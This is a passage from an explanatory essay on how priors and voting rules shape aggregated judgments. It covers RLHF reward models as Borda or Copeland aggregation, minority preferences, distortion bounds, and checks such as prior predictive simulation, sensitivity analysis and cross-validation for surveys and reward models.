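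In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 options, setting L at 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate. With malicious voters added, the method did poorly without a limit and better with one. However, all the honest voters shared the same underlying preferences, so the simulations could not test what happens to a sincere minority.

The harm to that minority depends on what the organiser does when the result is near zero. If the organiser asks more people, a small L only delays the decision. If the organiser drops the proposal, the patients lose because there are few of them. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would let the organiser set a larger L. Five patients with verified accounts could then move the result all the way to 10 if L were at least 2.

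## Learning a reward model from pooled votes

AI developers combine votes in much the same way when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer pools the votes of all annotators and fits a single reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is a pretrained language model altered to output a score instead of text. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

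In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable. If they split 60–40, the model treats this as a small difference in quality that people perceive with error, not as two groups who want different things. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so the developer assumes that the features the model learned in pretraining capture whatever people care about.

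A fitted reward model can replace annotators in later projects. In one training stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels and instead scores every response with an existing open reward model built on the language model Qwen3-8B. The assumptions behind those scores therefore carry over to the model being trained.

### The Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, which here is an option's average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a separate score for every option, and a ridge penalty that keeps the scores finite. Without the penalty, the result holds because each option's predicted average share equals its actual average share at the best fit, and a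 higher score always means a higher predicted share.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. Response B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

| Comparison | Annotators' votes | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
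|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model gets every pair wrong but matches each response's average. More votes would not help, because this happens even with unlimited data.

Choosing B is not obviously a mistake. Nobody ranks it last, and if people get 2 points of utility from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third, B averages 1.4 and A averages 1.2. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and critics say this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. But developers who think they are measuring quality may not realise they have chosen a voting rule.

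Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this rule gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the average for B would fall to 40% and A would win.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The result also depends on which pairs the developer asks about. If every question compares A with B, A wins 60 to 40. If half do and the rest are divided equally between the other two pairs, A and B tie. If fewer than half do, B, the Borda winner, moves ahead. The choice of pairs therefore acts as an assumption about the answer and, unlike most priors, doesn't lose influence as votes accumulate.

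Developers usually draw responses from a language model and ask people to compare them, rather than choosing each pair individually. In the example, if the developer draws both responses independently, B leads whenever C makes up more than 20% of the draws. Suppose A and B each make up 45% and C makes up 10%, so A leads. If the language model starts producing C in several wordings and C's share rises to 30%, B takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies are common in generated text, where the same answer can appear with different phrasing or length.

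Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule. In the example, the change reverses the result. A comes first because it beats both B and C, and the size of each majority no longer counts.

### Strong preferences and mixed instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions to show how pooling votes can hurt a minority. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. Providing it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of votes are against it.

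Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited votes. Except for some unusual distributions, the fitted model ranks the options correctly when people's deviations from each option's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That condition fails for the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

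They also tested pooling on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied. To measure the effect, they gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
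|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row estimates a distribution of scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, so judging it by the low end of that distribution penalises it. This reduced the failures by almost half but slightly reduced accuracy. Judging responses this way could also protect a minority that strongly objects to a response, but it would also penalise responses that a minority badly needs and others dislike.

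### When everyone agrees and the model does not

A Bradley-Terry model that gives every response its own score never contradicts a unanimous preference, provided all pairs receive the same number of votes. A reward model has to calculate its scores from features, which can break this guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of features, Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide class of similar methods can rank response C above response D even though every voter prefers D.

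An example adapted from their proof has two features, length and warmth, both measured relative to response C.

| Response | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 2 |

Suppose 60% of voters value length and warmth equally, and 40% want shorter responses and don't care about warmth. Response A is longer than B but equally warm, and B is longer than C by the same amount and also differs from it in warmth. The first group prefers A to B and B to C, and the second prefers the reverse, so each of these pairs splits 60–40. The best fit therefore gives B a score midway between those of A and C. Because the two differences in length are also equal, the difference in warmth adds nothing to the score, and the fitted weights are 0.27 on length and 0 on warmth.

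Everyone prefers D to C, the majority because D's extra warmth makes up for its being shorter, and the minority because it is shorter. But the model ranks D below C because D is shorter. A few votes comparing D with C don't correct this. If each of the first three pairs has 1,000 votes, the model still ranks D below C after ten unanimous votes for D, and ranks it above C after the eleventh.

Ge and colleagues show that the failure can occur even when every voter ranks every response. In their example, all voters agree on how to rank two nearly identical responses, so ranking them wrongly barely increases the model's loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement between voters limits how large the model's weights can grow. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence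 on how the model sets its weights within that limit.

Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for majorities. Even when the features can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward can produce a different one. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both failures can still occur even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that the unanimity failure can still occur with small neural networks that have limits on their weights. These proofs use specially constructed sets of responses, so they show that the failures are possible but not how often they occur.

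### Repairs to the fitting rule

Ge and colleagues propose building the ranking from the top down. For each position, their rule goes through the remaining responses, starting with the one that wins the most majority contests, and picks the first that some weighted sum of features can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and, when the features allow it, matches the majority's ranking. However, the rule relies on the features being able to represent every voter's ranking.

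Another option is to change the questions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under further assumptions, that unanimity holds for weighted sums if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and have the same size. Majority preferences can still lose. Random directions also made it possible to estimate a group's average preferences from one vote per person, but a developer comparing a language model's responses gets whatever directions that model produces. Hollender and Kraiczy also describe a 2025 method by Procaccia and colleagues that reweights votes to reduce the influence of near-copies.

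Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, accept that the features may be inadequate. They add a correction to each response's weighted sum and find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and majority preference. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it.

A new response has no correction, so the developer must score it from the weights alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also add a penalty for each comparison the weights get wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, these weights violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than ordinary Bradley-Terry weights. The improvement is modest, and it helps minorities only where they agree with everyone else, because respecting a majority preference means overruling the minority.

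Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give minorities a proportional share instead. With two responses and a 51–49 split, a model trained only to maximise reward always gives the majority's response. Their method estimates the largest share of people who could have each response as their favourite, then bases the probability of giving that response on this share. In the example with A, B and C, at most 60% can have A as their favourite, because only 60% prefer it to B. The same reasoning gives at most 40% for B and 0% for C. These limits add up to 100%, so the shares must be 60%, 40% and 0%. In other cases the pairwise votes are consistent with several sets of shares, and the method can guarantee only a weaker form of proportionality.

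Another approach keeps individual preferences separate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. This requires the developer to record who cast each vote and collect enough votes from each person to estimate their preferences.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

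A method can follow majority preferences and still choose a response that gives people lower average utility than another would. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person votes according to a Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity k. When k is high, people nearly always choose the option they prefer.

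If each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited voters. This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. More reliable voters make the worst case worse because their votes carry less information about strength of preference. At k = 1, a person with a strong preference votes for it noticeably more often than a person with a weak one. At k = 10, even moderate preferences produce almost the same vote every time.

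Suppose k = 10 and 30% of people get utility 1 from response X and 0 from Y, while the other 70% get 0 from X and 0.1 from Y. The first group nearly always votes for X, and the second votes for Y 73% of the time. Y wins with 51% of the vote, although X's average utility (0.30) is 4.3 times Y's (0.07). A population in which everyone slightly prefers Y would produce the same pooled votes, so no method can use them to tell the two populations apart.

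If there is no limit on how far training can change the language model, RLHF's distortion is at least about k and at most of order k². Developers normally limit the change to keep the trained model close to the reference model they started from. With that limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it can be unbounded even at a fixed k if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

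An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), skips the reward model and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise votes. It matches the best possible worst-case guarantee, with or without the limit, but it doesn't give a better result every time. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A, which wins both of its contests, although B had the higher average utility under the 2, 1 and 0 points assumed there.

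The guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, obtain the same bound for every group specified in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method gives different responses to users in different groups and needs only one vote per person. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF.

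The method still needs enough voters from each group, so for a given accuracy, the total number of votes required is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, the total is ten times what it would be at 10%. The method also depends on being able to treat users differently, so it suits choices such as coffee or a chatbot's tone better than a policy that has to be the same for everyone.

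### The reference model as a prior

In standard RLHF, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the trained model departs from the reference model. If b is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model satisfies

trained probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / b)

This has the same form as Bayes's theorem, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to give response A as response B, and two of three voters prefer B. The maximum likelihood reward is higher for B than for A by ln 2, or about 0.69. With b = 1, the votes divide the odds for A by 2, from 9 to 4.5, so A still has a probability of 82%. With b = 0.1, they divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and B has a probability of 99%.

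| Penalty strength b | Chance of B, rewards from the votes alone | Chance of B, one phantom vote added each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 86% |

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, two votes out of three for B make it 69% likely that most people prefer B. Neither extreme reflects this evidence. With b = 0.1, the trained model gives B almost every time, even though B leads by only one vote. With b = 1, it mostly gives A, and it would do the same if two million out of three million people preferred B, because the reward depends on the share of votes, not their number. An ordinary prior loses influence as votes accumulate, but the reference model keeps its full influence unless the developer changes b.

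This matters most for views that the reference model rarely expresses. With b = 1, raising a response from 1% to 50% against a single alternative takes a reward advantage of 4.6 points, equivalent to winning 99% of the votes. A smaller b reduces the advantage needed, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. At b = 0.1, an error of 0.1 points multiplies the odds by 2.7.

### Same votes, different base models

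The base model, the pretrained model a developer builds on, can also affect the reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

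They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "love". Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On the positive prompts, Gemma-based models also ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher.

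Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then leveled off before closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen, a third base model, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

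Few of the comparisons were about achievement or relationships, so these numbers don't mean that a base model is worth 100,000 phantom votes. Plausibly, the votes contained little information about these topics, so the results depended mostly on the base model's existing tendencies. The same tendencies appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave to the words. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who found that differences between base models were largest at the start of training and then narrowed without disappearing.

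The study tested mainly one-word answers, and it didn't measure whether either base model favoured the views of a minority among the annotators. But a developer with a few thousand votes on a moral question has far less data than it took for the reward models built on Llama and Gemma to converge. If a minority's concerns rarely come up in those votes, the choice of base model may affect how the reward model treats those concerns more than the minority's own votes do. A developer who uses the same base model for the reward model and the reference also introduces its tendencies twice, and weakening the penalty reduces only the reference's influence.

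### Votes predicted by a language model

A language model can also predict how people would have voted on questions they never answered. Treating these predictions as votes gives the model's assumptions as much weight as real people's votes. Suppose a community has a large group of 900 people, 80% of whom would vote yes on a proposal, and a small group of 100, 30% of whom would. A random tenth of each group votes, and a language model predicts the votes of the 900 people who didn't.

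If the model predicts yes for everyone, it is right 75% of the time, which may look acceptable. But this raises the small group's apparent support from 30% to 93%, because 90 predicted yes votes are added to its 3 real ones. Using predicted probabilities instead helps only if they differ between the groups. If the model gives everyone an 80% chance of saying yes, the small group's estimated support is still 75%, because its 90 predictions outnumber its 10 real votes.

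The analyst can correct for this by comparing the predictions with the real votes in each group. In the small group, the model predicted yes for all ten voters but only three said yes, so the analyst lowers the prediction for that group by 70 points, to 30%. The margin of error is about 28 points, the same as using the ten votes without the language model. The predictions would reduce that margin only if they differed between supporters and opponents within the small group.

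Simulated opinions are less risky when they are used only to test a method. Brodkey and colleagues ran a second experiment on ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question, and their method again reduced distortion in every group. Because the ratings are known, they can be used to check the method whether or not any real group holds those opinions.

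## Testing whether the result comes from the votes or the prior

After an analyst chooses the questions, features, prior and voting rule, several checks can show how much of the result comes from the votes. Suppose 20 randomly chosen residents of a city vote on a policy, and 13 favour it. An official will adopt the policy only if the probability that most residents favour it is above 0.90.

| Prior | Phantom votes | Estimated support | Probability that most residents favour it | Decision |
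|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 64% | 0.91 | adopt |
| Beta(5, 5) | 10 | 60% | 0.87 | do not adopt |
| Beta(20, 20) | 40 | 55% | 0.78 | do not adopt |

Under all three priors the estimate is that most residents are in favour, but the official adopts the policy only under the weakest one.

### Running the method with no votes

The easiest check is to run the method before entering any votes. All three priors then give a probability of 0.50, so none of them favors the policy in advance. A Beta(9, 3) prior, perhaps taken from an earlier survey of 12 people, gives 0.97, so the official would adopt the policy before anyone had voted. That prior might be a good forecast, but the decision would not be based on the new votes.

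The three symmetric priors look identical in this run, although one is 20 times as strong as another. The analyst can tell them apart by simulating surveys from each prior, which gives what Whelan calls the prior predictive distribution. The share of 20-person surveys that split 15–5 or more unevenly is 57% under Beta(1, 1), 24% under Beta(5, 5) and 9% under Beta(20, 20). If about a quarter of past surveys on similar questions were that uneven, Beta(5, 5) fits them best.

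Whelan uses the same distribution to check the fairness conditions described earlier. The Haldane prior, for example, gives a split vote zero probability in the limit.

Simulated votes are especially useful when the prior is on feature weights, because the weights' combined effect is hard to guess. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two cases differ by one unit on a single feature, the prior gives only a 3% chance that people divide more unevenly than 90–10. If they differ by one unit on each of 16 features, the chance is 58%. A prior that seems cautious can therefore imply near-unanimity on most comparisons that involve many features.

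A rough equivalent for a reward model is to check how the base model ranks the responses before any training on votes. These runs can show what a prior implies, but not whether it is right.

### Simulating voters with known preferences

The next check is to invent a population, draw votes from it and see whether the method recovers what the analyst put in. The simulated survey should be as small as the real one. With 20 voters, the official needs 13 yes votes under Beta(1, 1), 14 under Beta(5, 5) and 15 under Beta(20, 20), so she would adopt the policy this often:

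| True support | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(5, 5) | Beta(20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | 42% | 25% | 13% |
| 70% | 77% | 61% | 42% |

The strong prior nearly eliminates mistaken adoptions, but it also makes the official miss most real majorities of 60%. Which mistake matters more depends on the policy and can't be determined from the simulation.

The table also shows that a posterior probability is not an error rate. After 13 yes votes, the Beta(1, 1) analyst reports a 9% chance that no majority favours the policy. Yet in an evenly divided city, the official would adopt the policy 13% of the time. The 9% is an average over the levels of support that the analyst considers plausible, while the 13% assumes an even split.

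Election auditors have studied this gap. They check a reported winner by examining randomly chosen paper ballots, and in a Bayesian audit they stop once the posterior probability that the reported winner is wrong falls below a set limit. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) simulated 1,000 audits of a tied election with 100,000 votes, using a prior of half a phantom vote for each candidate. The sample doubled in stages from 200 ballots to as many as 51,200. The audits wrongly confirmed the reported winner at a rate many times higher than the limit.

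Repeated checking is part of the reason. If our official checks the votes after 20 people and again after 40, her chance of adopting the policy in an evenly divided city rises from 13% to 16% under Beta(1, 1). *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that limits the error rate. For one class of priors, keeping the error rate to 5% means stopping only when the posterior probability of a wrong winner is below 4.8%.

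A simulation should also include a minority. Suppose 80% of residents belong to a group in which 75% favour the policy, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 25% do. Overall support is 65%, so a random sample of 20 would contain 13 supporters on average. A city with 65% support in both groups would produce the same distribution of results. The method therefore can't recover the minority's view unless the survey records who belongs to which group. Even then, a random sample of 20 will include no one from a 5% minority in about 36% of surveys.

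Testing a method on simulated voters who fit the analyst's model perfectly makes it look better than it is. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists the prior for analysing the data separately from any priors for designing the study, such as those used to generate simulated data. A method for moral surveys could instead be tested on simulated people who follow if-then rules or care about a feature missing from the analyst's list, though this covers only the problems that somebody thought to include.

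### Refitting with other priors and codings

Drug companies also have an interest in choosing a favourable prior. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) makes non-binding recommendations for dealing with this. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), the draft recommends that companies justify their priors, quantify how much those priors influence the results, and test whether the conclusions hold under other priors. *bayprior* (2026), which presents software for these tasks, says the draft doesn't prescribe particular tools.

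In a moral survey, the alternatives should include different feature codings as well as different priors. In the earlier example of a voter who saved a girl over an old man, changing how the analyst recorded age moved the prediction for a boy against an old woman from 50% to 92%. Three priors and three codings make nine fits, and the analyst should choose them before seeing the votes, because afterward it is easy to find a set of alternatives that all agree.

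Glickman recommends comparing ridge, pseudo-vote and phantom-vote fits, and treats agreement between them as support for a conclusion. But all three pull scores towards the middle, so their agreement gives little evidence about whether the middle is the right default. The three priors on the city's policy are also all symmetric, so comparing them only tests how strong the prior should be. The analyst needs an asymmetric prior to test which direction it should pull.

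The analyst should also check whether the votes would be surprising under each prior. Under Beta(20, 20), 18 or more yes votes out of 20 would occur about once in 600 surveys. If 18 people did say yes, the analyst should question the prior rather than report a compromise between the prior and the votes. Thirteen or more yes votes would occur 18% of the time, so 13 would not be surprising. This check can never count against Beta(1, 1), because every number of yes votes is equally likely under that prior.

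### Stating the prior's strength in votes

Most readers will find a prior's strength easier to judge as a number of phantom votes than as Beta parameters or a ridge penalty. Beta(20, 20), for example, adds 40 phantom votes to the survey's 20 real ones. Statisticians call the number of phantom votes the prior's effective sample size. Real votes make up 91% of the total under Beta(1, 1), 67% under Beta(5, 5) and 33% under Beta(20, 20).

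*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) suggests starting with at least as many real votes as phantom ones, and with at least 20 for a yes-or-no question. The survey meets both standards under the two weaker priors, but under Beta(20, 20) it would need another 20 people.

Phantom votes matter most for options with few real votes, so the analyst should also report the ratio for the least-compared options. There may be no fixed number to report for the reference model in language-model training, because its influence doesn't fade as votes accumulate.

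### Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

The vote was 13–7 in favour of the policy, so a prior reverses the estimated majority only if it adds over six more phantom votes against the policy than for it. Beta(1, 8) does this, bringing the totals to 14 in favour and 15 against, and so does Beta(20, 27). Someone who rejects the majority finding has to defend a prior with that large a margin against the policy.

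The decision to adopt is much more fragile than the majority, which would take four changed votes to reverse. Raising the prior from 1 to about 1.5 phantom votes each way lowers the probability to 0.90. If one supporter had voted no, the probability under Beta(1, 1) would be 0.81, which is enough to reverse the decision. Leaving one supporter out would make it 0.87.

The 0.90 threshold needs the same scrutiny. It suits someone who considers wrongly adopting the policy nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.50, and the official would adopt the policy under all three priors.

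With 20 votes, the analyst can try every possible removal. For large surveys, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers a shortcut. The analyst estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the model to confirm that the order has changed. The shortcut can still miss some reversals.

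They applied it to past votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the model in second place had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model.

A ranking this sensitive shows that the top two scores were almost equal, and a table of ranks doesn't include that information. It doesn't show that the two votes were mistakes or that the leader is worse. The same caution applies to the earlier options A and B, whose order depended on whether the prior was weaker or stronger than a third of a phantom vote each way.

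### Predicting votes left out of the fit

The checks so far measure how much the result depends on the assumptions. To see whether the assumptions lead to accurate predictions, the analyst can fit the model to some of the votes and predict the rest. This test shows different things depending on which votes the analyst leaves out.

| Votes left out | What good predictions support |
|---|---|
| Some of each person's votes | Applying the model to more answers from the same people |
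| Every vote from some people | Applying it to people who did not vote, if they resemble those who did |
| Every vote on one kind of case | Applying it to kinds of case that nobody voted on |

Kim and colleagues tested their model only on people whose other votes they had used to fit it. This suits their aim of learning individual values from few answers, but it doesn't test predictions for someone who has never voted or for a dilemma unlike any in the data. They could have tested predictions for unfamiliar dilemmas by, for example, leaving every dilemma involving an animal out of the fitting.

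Leaving out whole kinds of case can also help the analyst choose between codings. For example, the three earlier codings disagree on choices between boys and old women. If the survey contains votes on such choices, the analyst can set those votes aside and see which coding predicts them best.

Small surveys measure accuracy only roughly. The largest group that Kim and colleagues tested had 128 people with five votes each to predict, or 640 votes in all. Even if those votes were independent, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% would be more than 3 percentage points. An accuracy of 100% is also not a realistic target, because people who were repeatedly asked the same contested kidney questions gave their own usual answer less than 90% of the time.

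### Choosing the prior's strength by cross-validation

Analysts can use the same idea to choose the prior's strength. In cross-validation, they split the votes into several parts, called folds, and predict each fold from the others under a range of prior strengths. They pick the strength that gives the left-out votes the highest total log-likelihood, calculated without the prior's penalty. Glickman used ten folds of individual baseball games, but notes that an analyst might leave out all of a team's games instead to judge predictions for new teams.

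One of Glickman's two cautions is that a very small or one-sided dataset may not contain enough information to choose a stable value. In the survey of 20, for example, suppose the analyst predicts each vote from the other 19, using r phantom votes on each side.

| Survey result | Best value of r |
|---|---|
| 14 yes, 6 no | about 5 |
| 13 yes, 7 no | about 12 |
| 12 yes, 8 no | no limit: ignore the votes and predict 50% |

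Changing one vote switches the best-scoring prior between a moderate one and one that gives the survey no weight. Glickman recommends looking at the whole curve of scores, not just its peak, and here the curve is almost flat. With 13 yes votes, the combined probability of the left-out votes is only 1.3 times as high at the best value of r as at r = 1.

He also cautions that the usual standard errors leave out part of the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the chosen strength had been known in advance. A better method is to resample the votes many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of strength. In the survey, many resamples would contain 12 or 14 yes votes, and the chosen prior would swing between the extremes in the table.

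When cross-validation is this unstable, Glickman suggests relying on expert judgment or a prior specified in advance. Results from many earlier questions on similar subjects would also help, because they show how unevenly people usually divide.

### What good predictions leave open

A model can predict well overall but poorly for a minority, as can happen with shrinkage. Suppose the 20 residents include 16 from the larger group, of whom 12 favour the policy, and four from the smaller group, of whom one does. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right for 65% of all residents, but for 75% of the larger group and only 25% of the smaller one. The smaller the minority, the less its errors affect overall accuracy. If a group casts 5% of the votes, a model that gets all of them wrong instead of half loses only 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

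Reporting accuracy for each group exposes this problem, although four people are too few to measure it well. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior for each group, there is a 98% chance that most of the larger group favours the policy and an 81% chance that most of the smaller group doesn't. Better predictions would not settle how to handle this disagreement, because even if a model predicts every minority vote correctly, the voting rule that uses those predictions can still make the minority lose every time.

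Predicting left-out votes well also doesn't show that a prior is legitimate. Left-out votes are a fair test of a prior meant to forecast opinion, but not of one with moral content, such as a right the designer wants to protect. If most voters share a prejudice against that right, a prior that incorporates the prejudice will predict their votes better than one that protects the right, and the test will favor it.

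Even an accurate forecast may rest on information that people don't want others to use, such as their sex or nationality. The people affected should decide whether to use it and who sets the prior. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* suggests that the FDA's draft may let a company rely directly on posterior probabilities if it agrees the prior with the agency beforehand. Apparently no approved application has yet relied on this alone. A city could similarly ask supporters and opponents of a policy to agree on a range of priors before the vote. This would stop the analyst from choosing a prior to suit the result, though the agreed priors could still be wrong.

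### What to publish and when to decide

A published result should let readers repeat these checks. It should disclose:

- how the analyst recruited the voters, and which affected groups are missing or barely present
- the wording of the questions, how the analyst chose them, and the features and response model
- the prior, the reasons for it, its strength in votes, and whether the analyst fixed it before seeing the votes
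- any tuning procedure, and whether the stated uncertainty allows for it
- the results under every prior and coding tried, and the smallest change that reverses the decision
- the accuracy of predictions for each group, with a description of which votes the analyst left out
- the code, the random seeds and as much of the voting data as privacy allows

For the city's policy, the main finding would be that 13 of 20 randomly chosen residents were in favour, and that the probability of majority support is between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the prior. The report would also state that the policy passes the 0.90 threshold only under the weakest prior, and that one changed vote would reverse this. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* similarly recommends that when an audit ends early, the probability reached should be published with a statement that it missed the target.

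When reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the best response is to collect more votes if there is time. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) proposes that an audit can stop when the evidence satisfies everyone who applies Bayes's theorem properly. If another 20 residents also split 13–7, the three probabilities would become 0.97, 0.96 and 0.91, and the official could adopt the policy under any of the priors. The probability of at least 13 yes votes from the next 20 people is 55% under Beta(1, 1) and 28% under Beta(20, 20). Requiring all three priors to support adoption also limits the harm from checking twice. In an evenly divided city, the official would adopt the policy 5% of the time, compared with 16% under Beta(1, 1) alone.

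When a question is not identifiable from the votes, collecting more votes of the same kind won't help. For example, if each person votes on only one of two policies, more such votes won't show who loses on both. An analyst who knows little about a minority has to recruit more of its members.

Reporting a tie makes sense when the votes barely separate two options and nobody has to choose between them yet. The report should say that the evidence is too weak to rank them, not that the group values them equally. If someone has to choose, flipping a coin or following a rule agreed in advance is more honest than relying on a ranking that depends on a fraction of a phantom vote from the prior.

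Declining to decide is appropriate when the result depends on a moral prior that the group hasn't accepted, or when the people with the most at stake are missing from the votes. But declining usually leaves the current policy in place, which may harm someone, so the official should say what will happen in the meantime and what evidence or agreement would reopen the question.
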